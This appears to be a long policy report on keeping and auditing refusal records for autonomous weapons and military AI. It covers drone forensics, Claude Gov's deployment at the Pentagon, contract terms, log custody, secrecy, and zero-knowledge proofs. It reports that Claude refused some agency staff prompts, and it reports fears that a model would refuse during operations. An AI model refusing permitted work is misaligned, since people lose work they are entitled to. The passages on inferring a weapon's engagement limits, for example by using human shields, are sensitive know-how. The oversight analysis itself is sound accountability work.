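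Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage. They could read terrain images used for navigation and code that, they said, showed what the drones had been trained to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it picked its own target, probably the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

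The absence of antennas is weak evidence by itself. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a pre-programmed route would not need them either. The code is much better evidence, but it is unclear which drone it came from. The journalists saw the modules of two drones that had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Gizmodo writes as if the computer came from that drone's debris, while The Insider refers to the wreckage of other drones. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of its kind, provided the findings hold up.

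Even a perfect copy of the right drone's code would show only what the drone could do. None of these accounts mentions a log of what it detected or chose during the attack, so investigators cannot establish whether its software had selected the tanks, detected the people nearby or passed over another target first. Some drones in these attacks failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Without a log, a refusal to attack would look much the same from the outside as a broken fuse. A broken fuse is the obvious explanation here, and nothing suggests that these drones had rules under which they could refuse.

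If a drone cut off by jamming explodes without having sent or saved anything, it is impossible to verify afterwards what it saw or targeted. But a module that survives could hold a log as easily as it held terrain images, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, goes too far in arguing that verification becomes impossible whenever jamming cuts a drone off.

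### Sending, surviving or erasing

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send records home | They survive the loss of the weapon | Jamming or radio silence stops them |
| Protect the memory on board | It needs no radio link | Whoever finds the wreck gains custody |
| Erase the memory on capture | The enemy does not learn the limits and target profiles | The evidence goes too |

Sending the text back to base, as in the layered record, is the best choice whenever the weapon has a communications link. It would not have worked for drones like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas. Adding a transmitter would help defenders find the drones, and an army that wants weapons that emit no radio signals will not accept that to preserve its records.

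Protected memory works well for a drone that is meant to return. Airliner recorders can withstand an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, but a recorder in an expendable drone would sit beside a warhead. A hardened unit could also easily cost more than the computer in such a drone, which sells for a few hundred dollars. A small memory chip in the tail might survive some explosions. It would be more likely to survive crashes and failed detonations, which are the cases where a refusal is most likely to need explaining.

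The readable memory in the Russian drones helped investigators, but it also gave Ukraine a list of what the drones attack. Most armies would want to prevent that, and the obvious way is to erase the memory automatically. But erasure destroys evidence, and a hard landing at the drone's own base might trigger it. A unit could also delete an awkward log and blame the mechanism. Investigators would then face Wright's dilemma of error or intent with even less evidence.

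Encryption removes much of the need for erasure. The drone can encrypt each record as it is written, using a public key, while the private key stays at headquarters, so anyone who captures the drone cannot read its old records. The rules, maps and target profiles have to be readable in flight, but the drone could erase just those when it detects capture and leave the encrypted log intact. Investigators who recovered the wreck could then read the log only if the state that launched the drone supplied the key. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules on forensic investigation. Such rules would need to cover keys as well as access to wreckage, and a state that denies the attack is unlikely to hand over its keys.

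For a drone that sends no radio signals and will probably destroy itself, the most dependable record is one that its crew makes before launch. The launch station can keep an exact copy of everything loaded on board (software, rule set, map, target profile and permitted area), with the time and the name of the person who activated the drone. This requires no radio link and no storage on the drone. The copy cannot show what the drone did after launch, but the launching force could use it to establish which limits were in place and run the same software on video from other sources to see whether it would have refused to attack.

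## Refusals by a commercial model: who holds the log

An army that licenses a language model from a company also takes on the company's limits on how the model can be used. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, was using Claude, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System and is the integrator, the company that builds a model into a product for soldiers. If Claude declines a request in that system, the record of the refusal could be held by the military, Palantir, Anthropic or nobody.

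### Four places where a request can stop

Suppose a planner asks the targeting software for ways to strike a particular bridge. The request passes through four layers before an answer comes back.

| Layer | What a refusal looks like | Who can see it | Who could delete the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government network | A gateway blocks the request | Network administrators | Network administrators |
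| Integrator's platform | A message that the planner lacks permission, or an answer from a different model | The planner and platform administrators | Platform administrators, who may be contractors |
| Safety filter | An error or a blank answer | The planner, and whoever runs the filter | Whoever runs the filter |
| Model | A sentence declining to help, or a plan with a part missing | The planner, and any software that stores the answer | Whoever controls that storage |

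The last two columns are inferences about a typical installation, and a contract can change them.

A model does not keep its own log. Its refusal is text that the platform may handle like any other successful reply, so a program that counts error messages might miss every refusal. Some developers mark refusals in a separate field, but that helps only if the integrator stores the field. The wording of a refusal is also weak evidence of why the model declined, as the experiments on stated reasons showed.

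Refusals can also disappear between layers. If the filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the model produces nothing to store. If the platform automatically sends a declined request to a second model, the planner sees a strike plan and never learns that the first model refused. To catch both, the platform should give each request one ID and record what happens to it at every layer.

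The fullest public description of a real installation is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. Much of this comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut.

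If Claude Gov declined to plan the strike on the bridge, Anthropic would have no direct way of finding out. It would not learn much from testing either, because it neither runs nor supervises the tests. Before each new model enters use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Only the customer can measure how often the model refuses.

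### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The argument was largely about who should set the limits, because the Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

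Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 26 February that the Defense Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump wrote that Anthropic wanted the department to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

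Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the proposal could fairly be called a veto, because an unanswered call could stop an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. Anthropic had no such veto over Claude Gov as installed, because it could not access the system.

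In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On 27 August a court in California struck down one designation, partly because it found that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Unlike the California court, the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

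The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and no decision appears to have followed. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, citing three earlier reversals. The surviving designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying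 with it.

### Refusals as evidence in court

The appeals court counted past refusals against Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also describes a fear in the Pentagon that people could die if the model refused during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the problems.

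The agency was almost certainly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Claude refused some prompts from its staff in 2025. According to the California ruling, they were using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, so those refusals are poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a targeting cell. Denial records that named the model version would have been much better evidence, because they could show how often Claude Gov had declined military requests. Neither side appears to have published that figure.

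The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to dislike such records, since a customer could cite a high number of refusals as evidence that the supplier is a risk. A low number would help the supplier, but a supplier that cannot see the log does not know whether the number is high or low.

A dispute over one operation suffers from the same lack of records. Steptoe reports evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The California ruling gives a different account of what may be the same episode. In that account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking with a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Since Anthropic cannot view the prompts, the executive must have heard about the use in some other way.

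The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates. According to Mondaq, the appeals court still found that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access afterwards. The majority was technically right about this, because training can make a model refuse on a network that its maker cannot reach. This can happen when neither the maker nor the user is watching, so nobody will learn of the refusal unless someone records it.

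Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news item. The same item cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael's department and its contractors control the logs that could confirm his statement.

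### What developers' contracts provide

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main terms and quotes part of the contract.

| Subject | Published term | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Cloud only, with no models on drones or other devices in the field | May a model in the cloud direct a weapon over a data link? |
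| Monitoring | OpenAI runs the safety filters and can update them | What do the filters record, and who keeps it? |
| Staff | Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" | May they read requests, and whom may they tell? |
| Breach | OpenAI can end the contract | How would it prove a breach? |

The published terms do not mention refusal logs, a retention period or an outside reviewer. OpenAI does claim it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. To do so, it would have to see either the requests or the filters' results, so some record probably exists, but it is unclear who holds it.

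The limit on weapons is narrower in the contract than in OpenAI's summary of it. The summary rules out any use of the models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract rules this out only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 permits some weapons to select and engage targets without further human intervention. OpenAI relies on the cloud-only rule to cover the remaining cases, assuming that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. That assumption is reasonable for a drone under jamming, but not for software at a headquarters that sends instructions to drones over a working link.

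Anthropic and OpenAI have each called the other's safeguards weak. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei described the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI says other developers have relied mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Claude Gov's two limits. Both companies were competing for the same customer. Without figures on what OpenAI's filters block or how often Claude Gov refuses, outsiders cannot tell which arrangement is more restrictive.

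Other developers' contracts probably leave less to monitor. A January 2026 memorandum from Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. If a supplier has accepted the clause without further limits, its terms prohibit only unlawful use. It is unconfirmed whether any of these contracts provides for refusal logs.

A buyer could ask for information about refusals before signing a contract. *Hands on the Trigger*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that suppliers of military AI demonstrate oversight, verification and explainability before they win a contract, and list known failure modes on a standard "model card". The card could also state how often the model refuses a fixed set of force requests.

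### What integrators log

Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, its general data platform, describes audit logs of who did what and when, which customers can export to their own security systems. Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, publishes a developers' guide to Lattice, its software for controlling them. The guide lists different error codes for a task that the assigned machine or program rejects and one that it attempts but fails. At least one supplier of weapons software therefore already makes a distinction similar to that between a refusal and a technical inability.

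The vendors' descriptions cover general products and do not show what Maven or any weapon in service records. An audit log of users' actions might show that the planner sent a request at 14:02 but not that the model refused it. An error code is also of little use later unless the customer keeps it. No independent test of either company's logs appears to be public. The closest thing to one is US Central Command's admission to Airwars that it could not tell whether AI had contributed to a strike in Iraq, and that may reflect how the command searched its records as much as what its software stored.

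### Three custody arrangements

The government or the supplier could hold the log alone, or they could share it. If they share it, each could keep a full copy, or the government could keep the contents while the supplier keeps only hashes and totals.

| Test | Government only | Supplier only | Split or duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier detect a breach of its terms? | No, unless somebody tells it | Often | Often with a full copy, seldom with hashes and totals alone |
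| Can the military keep operations secret? | Yes | No | Mostly, if the supplier has only hashes and totals |
| Can an outside reviewer compare two copies? | No | No | Yes, and a hash is enough to reveal a change |
| Can either side delete the record alone? | The government can | The supplier can | Not with two full copies. With a split, the government can destroy the contents but not the proof that they existed |

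Claude Gov comes close to government-only custody. OpenAI's arrangement might be any of the three.

The military has a serious objection to sharing the log. In April, after the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case went on, MeriTalk reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A log of prompts might also reveal which bridge the army plans to strike tomorrow, and each additional person or server that holds it gives spies another target. A company's managers also answer to shareholders, who are outside the chain of command.

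But the strength of this objection depends on the supplier's access. It is very strong if the supplier must approve a use while an operation is under way, and strong if the supplier reads prompts as they arrive. It is much weaker if the supplier learns three months later that the model refused 40 of 9,000 requests, because a total reported that late cannot delay an attack and reveals little about any one request.

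A usage limit is hard to enforce if nobody can check compliance. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, and the company could not directly see whether users kept to them. The supplier's remedy is also harder to use than the government's. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeals court that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. The government can make that choice from its own experience of the model, but a supplier has to learn of a breach before it can end a contract over it.

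Contract terms that nobody polices can still have a little force, because officials often follow them anyway and those who don't may worry about whistleblowers. The Pentagon also fought hard to remove two sentences that it claimed not to need, which suggests that it expected them to matter. However, it may have objected mainly on principle or feared that the model would refuse lawful requests.

Even with full access, a supplier could not be sure whether a breach had occurred. Refusals show only attempts at forbidden use, and a breach occurs when the model answers a forbidden request, so the supplier would also have to search the answered requests for the few that matter. Suppose users send 50,000 requests a day, 5 of them forbidden, and a filter flags 90 per cent of forbidden requests and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4 or 5 forbidden requests and about 500 permitted ones, so fewer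 than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. A risk score cannot prove a breach on its own, so somebody has to read the request. They may also need to know how the output was used, because a ranked list of vehicles looks the same whether it goes to an analyst or straight to a drone.

A split with limited reading rights is the best compromise:

1. The platform stores each request, the filter's result and the answer on the government's network, under one number.
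2. Every hour it sends the supplier a single hash covering all the new records. If the hash goes out even when there were no requests, it does not reveal how busy the unit is.
3. After a delay of some months, the supplier receives the number of requests and refusals for each model version.
4. A few cleared employees of the supplier read a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests on government premises.

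The government could still keep a request out of the log, and the supplier's hashes would not show it. Contracts also end, sometimes abruptly. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. If technicians delete a model's logs along with the model, they destroy the evidence of what it refused, so a removal order should require them to copy both first.

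Suppose a company employee with a security clearance finds that a unit has used the model to direct a drone in breach of the contract. Secrecy law may forbid her to tell the executives who could end the contract, because most of them will have no clearance. The contract should name someone at the company who has both the clearance to hear her report and the authority to act on it.

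## Auditability against operational security

Showing denial records to inspectors and judges risks leaks, just as showing them to a supplier does. Preventing such leaks is part of what militaries call operations security. *The National OPSEC Program*, an article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), applies the term to any situation where someone wants to "deny information to an outsider". That wording could cover both an enemy and a parliamentary committee, and much of the dispute over denial records comes from treating the two alike.

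### What an enemy learns when a drone holds fire

In the truck case, the software refused because it estimated four civilians where the limit was two, and the duty officer did not answer within 40 seconds. The table lists what an enemy could do with that record and similar ones. The periods in the table are estimates.

| Content of the record | How an enemy could use it | How long it stays sensitive |
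|---|---|---|
| The drone's position and the time | Predict the next patrol | Days or weeks, unless the unit repeats its routes |
| Sensor limits, such as smoke that hid a clinic | Make smoke | As long as the sensor, or a successor with the same weakness, is in service |
| Confidence threshold of 0.90 | Repaint or cover trucks until they score less | Until the threshold or the classifier changes |
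| Rule of engagement: at most two civilians nearby | Keep three people beside every launcher | Until the limit changes, and longer if later orders return to it |
| Hold fire after 40 seconds without an answer | Present many doubtful targets at once, so that requests expire | As long as the default and the staffing stay the same |
| A report from an informant | Find and punish the informant | For the informant's lifetime, and perhaps the family's |

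Informants' names come closest to staying sensitive forever. The 2009 US order on classified information automatically declassifies most historically valuable secrets after 25 years, but its exemptions protect the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction even after 50 years.

The record of a refusal reveals more to an enemy than the record of a strike because it shows conditions that protected a target, such as a truck carrying weapons, rather than conditions that failed to. The enemy could imitate those conditions by standing mannequins beside the truck, or create them by forcing four villagers to sit in its shade. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but an attacker must still take account of them if the enemy breaks that rule. A leak therefore endangers the villagers as well as the soldiers the weapons would be used against.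 This is the best reason for keeping the conditions secret, although no public case appears to show an enemy exploiting leaked denial records in this way.

Keeping a weapon's limits secret is also less effective than making the weapon hard to fool. The Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A drone that an adversary can stop by setting out three mannequins should do badly in such a test, whether or not the limit has leaked.

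An enemy can learn some limits by experiment. For example, it could park old trucks at different distances from a clinic and watch which ones the drones attack. Each trial can halve the range of possible answers, so seven trials can narrow a range of 1,000 metres to about eight. In practice, a drone might hold fire because it had run out of missiles, so the enemy would have to repeat the trial. An enemy that obtained a record giving the reason as "clinic at 150 metres, minimum 200" would know both why the drone held fire and what the limit was, without losing any trucks.

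### The argument for secrecy

To justify withholding a denial record from a particular reader, a commander has to establish that the record contains information the enemy does not already have, that the enemy could use that information while it still matters, that showing the record to this reader makes a leak appreciably more likely, and that the expected harm from a leak is greater than the benefit of the review.

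American bombing in Vietnam shows how much an operation's success can depend on what the enemy already knows. In 1966 communist forces kept escaping the worst of the raids. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a history of the investigation that followed, names routine paperwork as a likely cause for the B-52s. When an aircraft was due to cross between air traffic control zones, its operators had to file a flight plan and reserve an altitude. The next control centre then broadcast the route and times to its neighbours.

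In December 1966, two North Vietnamese army radio stations warned of 34 per cent of B-52 missions, on average eight and a half hours ahead. In April 1967, after commanders had adopted the investigators' recommendations, the stations warned of 5 per cent, on average less than half an hour ahead. Other changes may explain part of the fall, since the NSA had no comparison group and counted only two stations, but the fall is large enough to be good evidence that secrecy protected these operations. The likely source of the warnings was an ordinary administrative notice, and a monthly table of refusals by map square might look just as harmless to the clerk who publishes it.

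The same investigators found much less to gain for Rolling Thunder, the fighter-bomber campaign over North Vietnam, because enemy radar could detect the approaching aircraft. They considered changing how crews communicated with their refuelling tankers, but decided this would complicate refuelling without much reducing the enemy's warning. Hiding a drone's position is similarly pointless if villagers below can hear it.

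Some fields stay useful to an enemy longer than others. The drone's position at 09:41 is of little use by the following month, but the civilian limit is useful for as long as it is in force. A commander who suspects a leak can shorten that period by changing the limit, provided the new limit is still lawful. Timing therefore justifies withholding some fields temporarily, but seldom a whole record indefinitely.

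Adding readers raises the risk of a leak proportionally more when few people can already read the record. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year. With 500 military readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39.4 per cent. Adding five inspectors raises it to 39.7 per cent. If only ten people can read the record, the same five inspectors raise the chance from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. The objection to outside readers is therefore strongest for small, closely guarded programs.

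A military can keep its records secret from an enemy and still show them to a court or legislature. A judge who reads them in a secure room adds about as much risk as another staff officer with access. But secrecy limits what the judge may publish, so people outside the room must accept the conclusion without seeing the reasons.

### A speeding vehicle in 2017

On 11 May 2017 the US-led coalition against Islamic State struck a vehicle, and in August US Central Command admitted that the strike had killed two civilians. The military's assessment became public more than three years later. Airwars (2023) reports that, according to the assessment, the coalition struck the vehicle because of its speed, and that officials who reviewed footage recorded after the strike had quickly identified the dead as children.

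Central Command had an arguable reason to withhold the first fact, since fighters who learned that fast driving attracted missiles could slow down. The children's ages had no such value to an enemy. Secrecy concealed how serious the mistake was, as well as a method of choosing targets that outsiders could have criticised during the war. A redacted assessment could have disclosed the ages in 2017 and still protected the operational secret.

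On 3 May 2023, US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria, but the strike had killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer. CENTCOM admitted the misidentification in *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), released five and a half months after the investigation ended. It also said that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion because many of the supporting facts are classified.

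On the day of the strike on Masto, rescuers published photographs from the scene that outsiders could use to begin investigating. Without such photographs, secrecy could hide a mistaken refusal for much longer.

### Inspectors, divided records, delay and redaction

A cleared inspector can see every field, including the limit and the video, and may also notice what the unit missed. Airwars describes a 2015 strike in Iraq that killed a child whom targeting staff had taken for "an unknown heavy object". When officials reviewed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, they saw what might have been a smaller person. That review followed an allegation of civilian harm, which a refusal may not prompt, so an inspector of refusals would need the right to choose her own cases. Her full access means that a leak could expose the whole record. The public also cannot check her work, which is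 a serious weakness if her next promotion depends on the officers she inspects.

Storing fields separately reduces what one leak reveals. An engineer could see the sensor data and scores without the location, while a lawyer could see the rule and the outcome without the sensor's weaknesses. Anyone who obtains both parts can still use the timestamps to rejoin the record. Dividing the record also hides faults that involve several fields. If the software overcounts civilians only in rain over one town, neither the engineer nor the lawyer has enough information to notice. At least one reviewer therefore needs permission to combine the parts.

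Delaying release protects positions, but it works badly for sensor weaknesses that a later model inherits. A unit could release a drone's route after a fixed period, such as a month, but should withhold a confidence threshold until it has retired the classifier. Delay leaves victims and voters without the records in the meantime, and the release may never happen. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), a study of American surveillance orders, cites the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith, who found that courts forget many of the orders they seal, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposes a public cover sheet for each order with the length of the seal and the reasons for it. A denial record could carry a similar sheet, although publishing the sheet at once would reveal that a refusal had taken place.

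Redaction lets a unit publish part of a record while an independent body keeps proof of the original. Under the treaty that Gubrud and Altmann propose, a state could reveal selected details of an attack, and inspectors could verify them. Their paper does not specify the exact method. A reader could not check a redacted record against a single hash of the whole record, because recomputing that hash requires every byte. If the unit instead hashed each field separately, adding a different random secret to each, a reader could check the visible fields and confirm that each redacted field had an entry in the original.

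The visible fields may still give away the hidden ones. If the truck record reads "estimate 4, limit withheld, refused", the enemy learns that the limit is below four. A second refusal with an estimate of three, and a strike that went ahead with two civilians nearby, would reveal that the limit is two. The unit therefore has to withhold the estimate as well, and a reader of the redacted copy can no longer judge whether the refusal was correct. Officials may also redact what embarrasses them. The public copy of the NSA's Vietnam history helps guard against this with codes beside the gaps that identify the legal exemptions claimed, so a judge who holds the original could test whether each exemption applies.

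### Three refusals near one clinic

Totals can reveal where a system refused to use force, even though, unlike individual records, they contain no times, places or names. Suppose a unit reports three refusals for "protected site" in a week, and the only such site in its area is a clinic, so all three must have happened there. An enemy that had hidden a launcher beside the clinic that week learns that drones probably found the launcher and refused to attack it because of the clinic.

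The unit can publish totals for a longer period or a larger region. Suppose it is one of six units in a brigade whose area contains 12 protected sites, and each unit normally has three such refusals a week. A faulty map causes 20 extra refusals in one unit in one week. If refusals are independent and occur at a steady rate, a total varies randomly by about the square root of its expected size, so a reviewer can compare the 20 extra refusals with this variation.

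| Total published | What an enemy learns about the clinic | Normal total | Total with the fault | Increase compared with normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, one week | Every refusal was there, in a known week | 3 | 23 | 11.5 times |
| One unit, 13 weeks | Every refusal was there, in an unknown week | 39 | 59 | 3.2 times |
| Six units, one week | At least one refusal was probably there | 18 | 38 | 4.7 times |
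| Six units, 13 weeks | Some refusals were almost certainly there, but not when or how many | 234 | 254 | 1.3 times |

A longer period mainly hides the date. A larger region mainly hides the place, but less well than one might expect. If each of 18 refusals is equally likely to concern any of the 12 sites, the chance that at least one concerned the clinic is 1 − (11/12)¹⁸, or 79 per cent. An enemy with only one launcher in the region can infer the place with more confidence, because it knows where that launcher was.

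Reviewers lose the most information when a report combines refusals across both units and weeks. In the total for six units over 13 weeks, the 20 wrong refusals are hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy quarter. Even a reviewer who notices the increase cannot tell from the total which unit had the faulty map or when. A cleared inspector should therefore see each unit's weekly totals, while the public gets the brigade's quarterly total.

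Readers can also combine published totals to work out figures that were withheld. If the brigade reports 18 refusals and five of its six units report 15 between them, the sixth had three, even if it published nothing. If the brigade updates a running total for the year every Monday, readers can subtract the previous total to get each week's figure. Frankle and colleagues warn that statistics published too often could reveal too much when readers combine them with the timing of particular cases. The brigade should fix the period, the region and the publication date in advance and publish no other breakdown. Fixing them in advance also stops it from choosing the grouping that makes it look best.

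### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a record is true without revealing the record. Frankle and colleagues built and tested a system that uses such proofs for American court orders on electronic surveillance, which judges often seal so that suspects do not find out about them.

1. A judge approves a request to search an account and posts a hash of the account's name, with an added random secret, on a public ledger.
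2. The police ask a company for the data and post a hash of the account name in their request.
3. The police also post a proof that both hashes conceal the same name.
4. Anyone can check the proof, but members of the public do not learn the name.

A weaker version proves only that the name matches one of up to 1,000 posted hashes, which hides the date and the judge who approved the search.

Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof was 287 bytes, so even the jammed ten-kilobit link from the earlier examples could carry one in about a quarter of a second. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds for a single match and about a third of a second for a match among 1,000. The keys needed to make proofs took up hundreds of megabytes each, which would suit a headquarters better than a cheap drone.

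For a denial record, it would be useful to show that the civilian estimate was above the limit in force without revealing either number. Frankle and colleagues tested only whether someone knew the content behind a hash and whether two contents matched, but they suggest "less than" as a possible extension. Comparing two small numbers would probably add little computation to the hashing they tested, though this is an inference. Their longest test message was 1,232 bytes, and the text of the truck record is about three kilobytes. An army would therefore do better to hash the estimate and the limit as separate fields.

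The system's keys must also be generated securely, because anyone who learns or manipulates the random numbers used to create them might be able to prove false statements. Several institutions can create the keys together, which is secure if at least one of them is honest and destroys its part. Frankle and colleagues propose the Supreme Court and other reputable bodies for this role. For weapons, at least one participant should come from outside the defence ministry.

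A proof, like a hash, cannot ensure that the record matches real events, as Frankle and colleagues accept. It also cannot show that the limit was sensible. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* considers how a government could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it follows secret rules, and rules of engagement are often secret. But if a commander had set the limit at 50 civilians, the public could receive a valid proof that every strike stayed within it, so somebody with the authority to object has to read the rule itself.

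A related method, secure multi-party computation, can add up numbers while keeping each one secret. A unit with three refusals could split that number into random pieces, such as 58, −21 and −34, and send each piece to a different allied headquarters. Each headquarters adds the pieces it receives from all the units, and the three sums add up to the total number of refusals. No headquarters learns any unit's figure unless all three conspire. Frankle and colleagues simulated a version with 12 appeal courts and 1,000 judges, and the courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. An alliance might need this method, but a single army hardly would, because its own headquarters can collect the figures. The published total would still have to cover a large enough region and period.

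The surveillance system was a proof of concept. In 2018 MIT News reported that its designers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. No military appears to have published a trial of such proofs on records of force.

### Inspectors general, committees and courts

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has broad access to its records. But the secretary of defense may block an audit or investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets if national security requires it, and must then explain the decision to Congress. Denial records that contain current rules of engagement could plausibly fall under this exception, so a law that relies on the inspector general should explicitly address these records.

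Congress already receives secret information about autonomous weapons, but as lists of systems. According to DefenseScoop (2024), a law for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports on approved weapons, waivers and weapons under review. The first is due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement runs until the end of 2029. A later law adds a notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The Pentagon must also tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the committees should know if an unpublished revision is in force. None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to report individual refusals, or even their number.

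The public gets less information. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson disclosed that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. After the 2023 update, officials declined to say whether any particular weapon was under review and gave no explicit reason, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The 2019 answer in effect published a total of zero, and an annual number would probably not help an enemy much more. Some unclassified information also stays unpublished, including, according to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026.

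Courts can hear secret evidence, but this puts one of the parties at a disadvantage. In some British civil cases, a judge may consider government material that the other party cannot see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party but generally cannot discuss the material with them. In American criminal cases, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If the government withholds evidence that a fair trial requires, the judge can dismiss the charges. An operator on trial for overriding a refusal might therefore go free if the army will not disclose the civilian limit.

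Governments can release detailed records without releasing everything. The New York Times has obtained more than a thousand American assessments of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars. It also obtained 66 partly redacted pages about a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Those pages disclosed that trees and a courtyard overhang had restricted the camera's view, a sensor limit that any enemy could guess. The Dutch defence ministry published a database of every weapon its F-16s had used in the Iraq and Syria campaign. Because these releases concern weapons that were used, they offer little precedent for publishing records of refusals.

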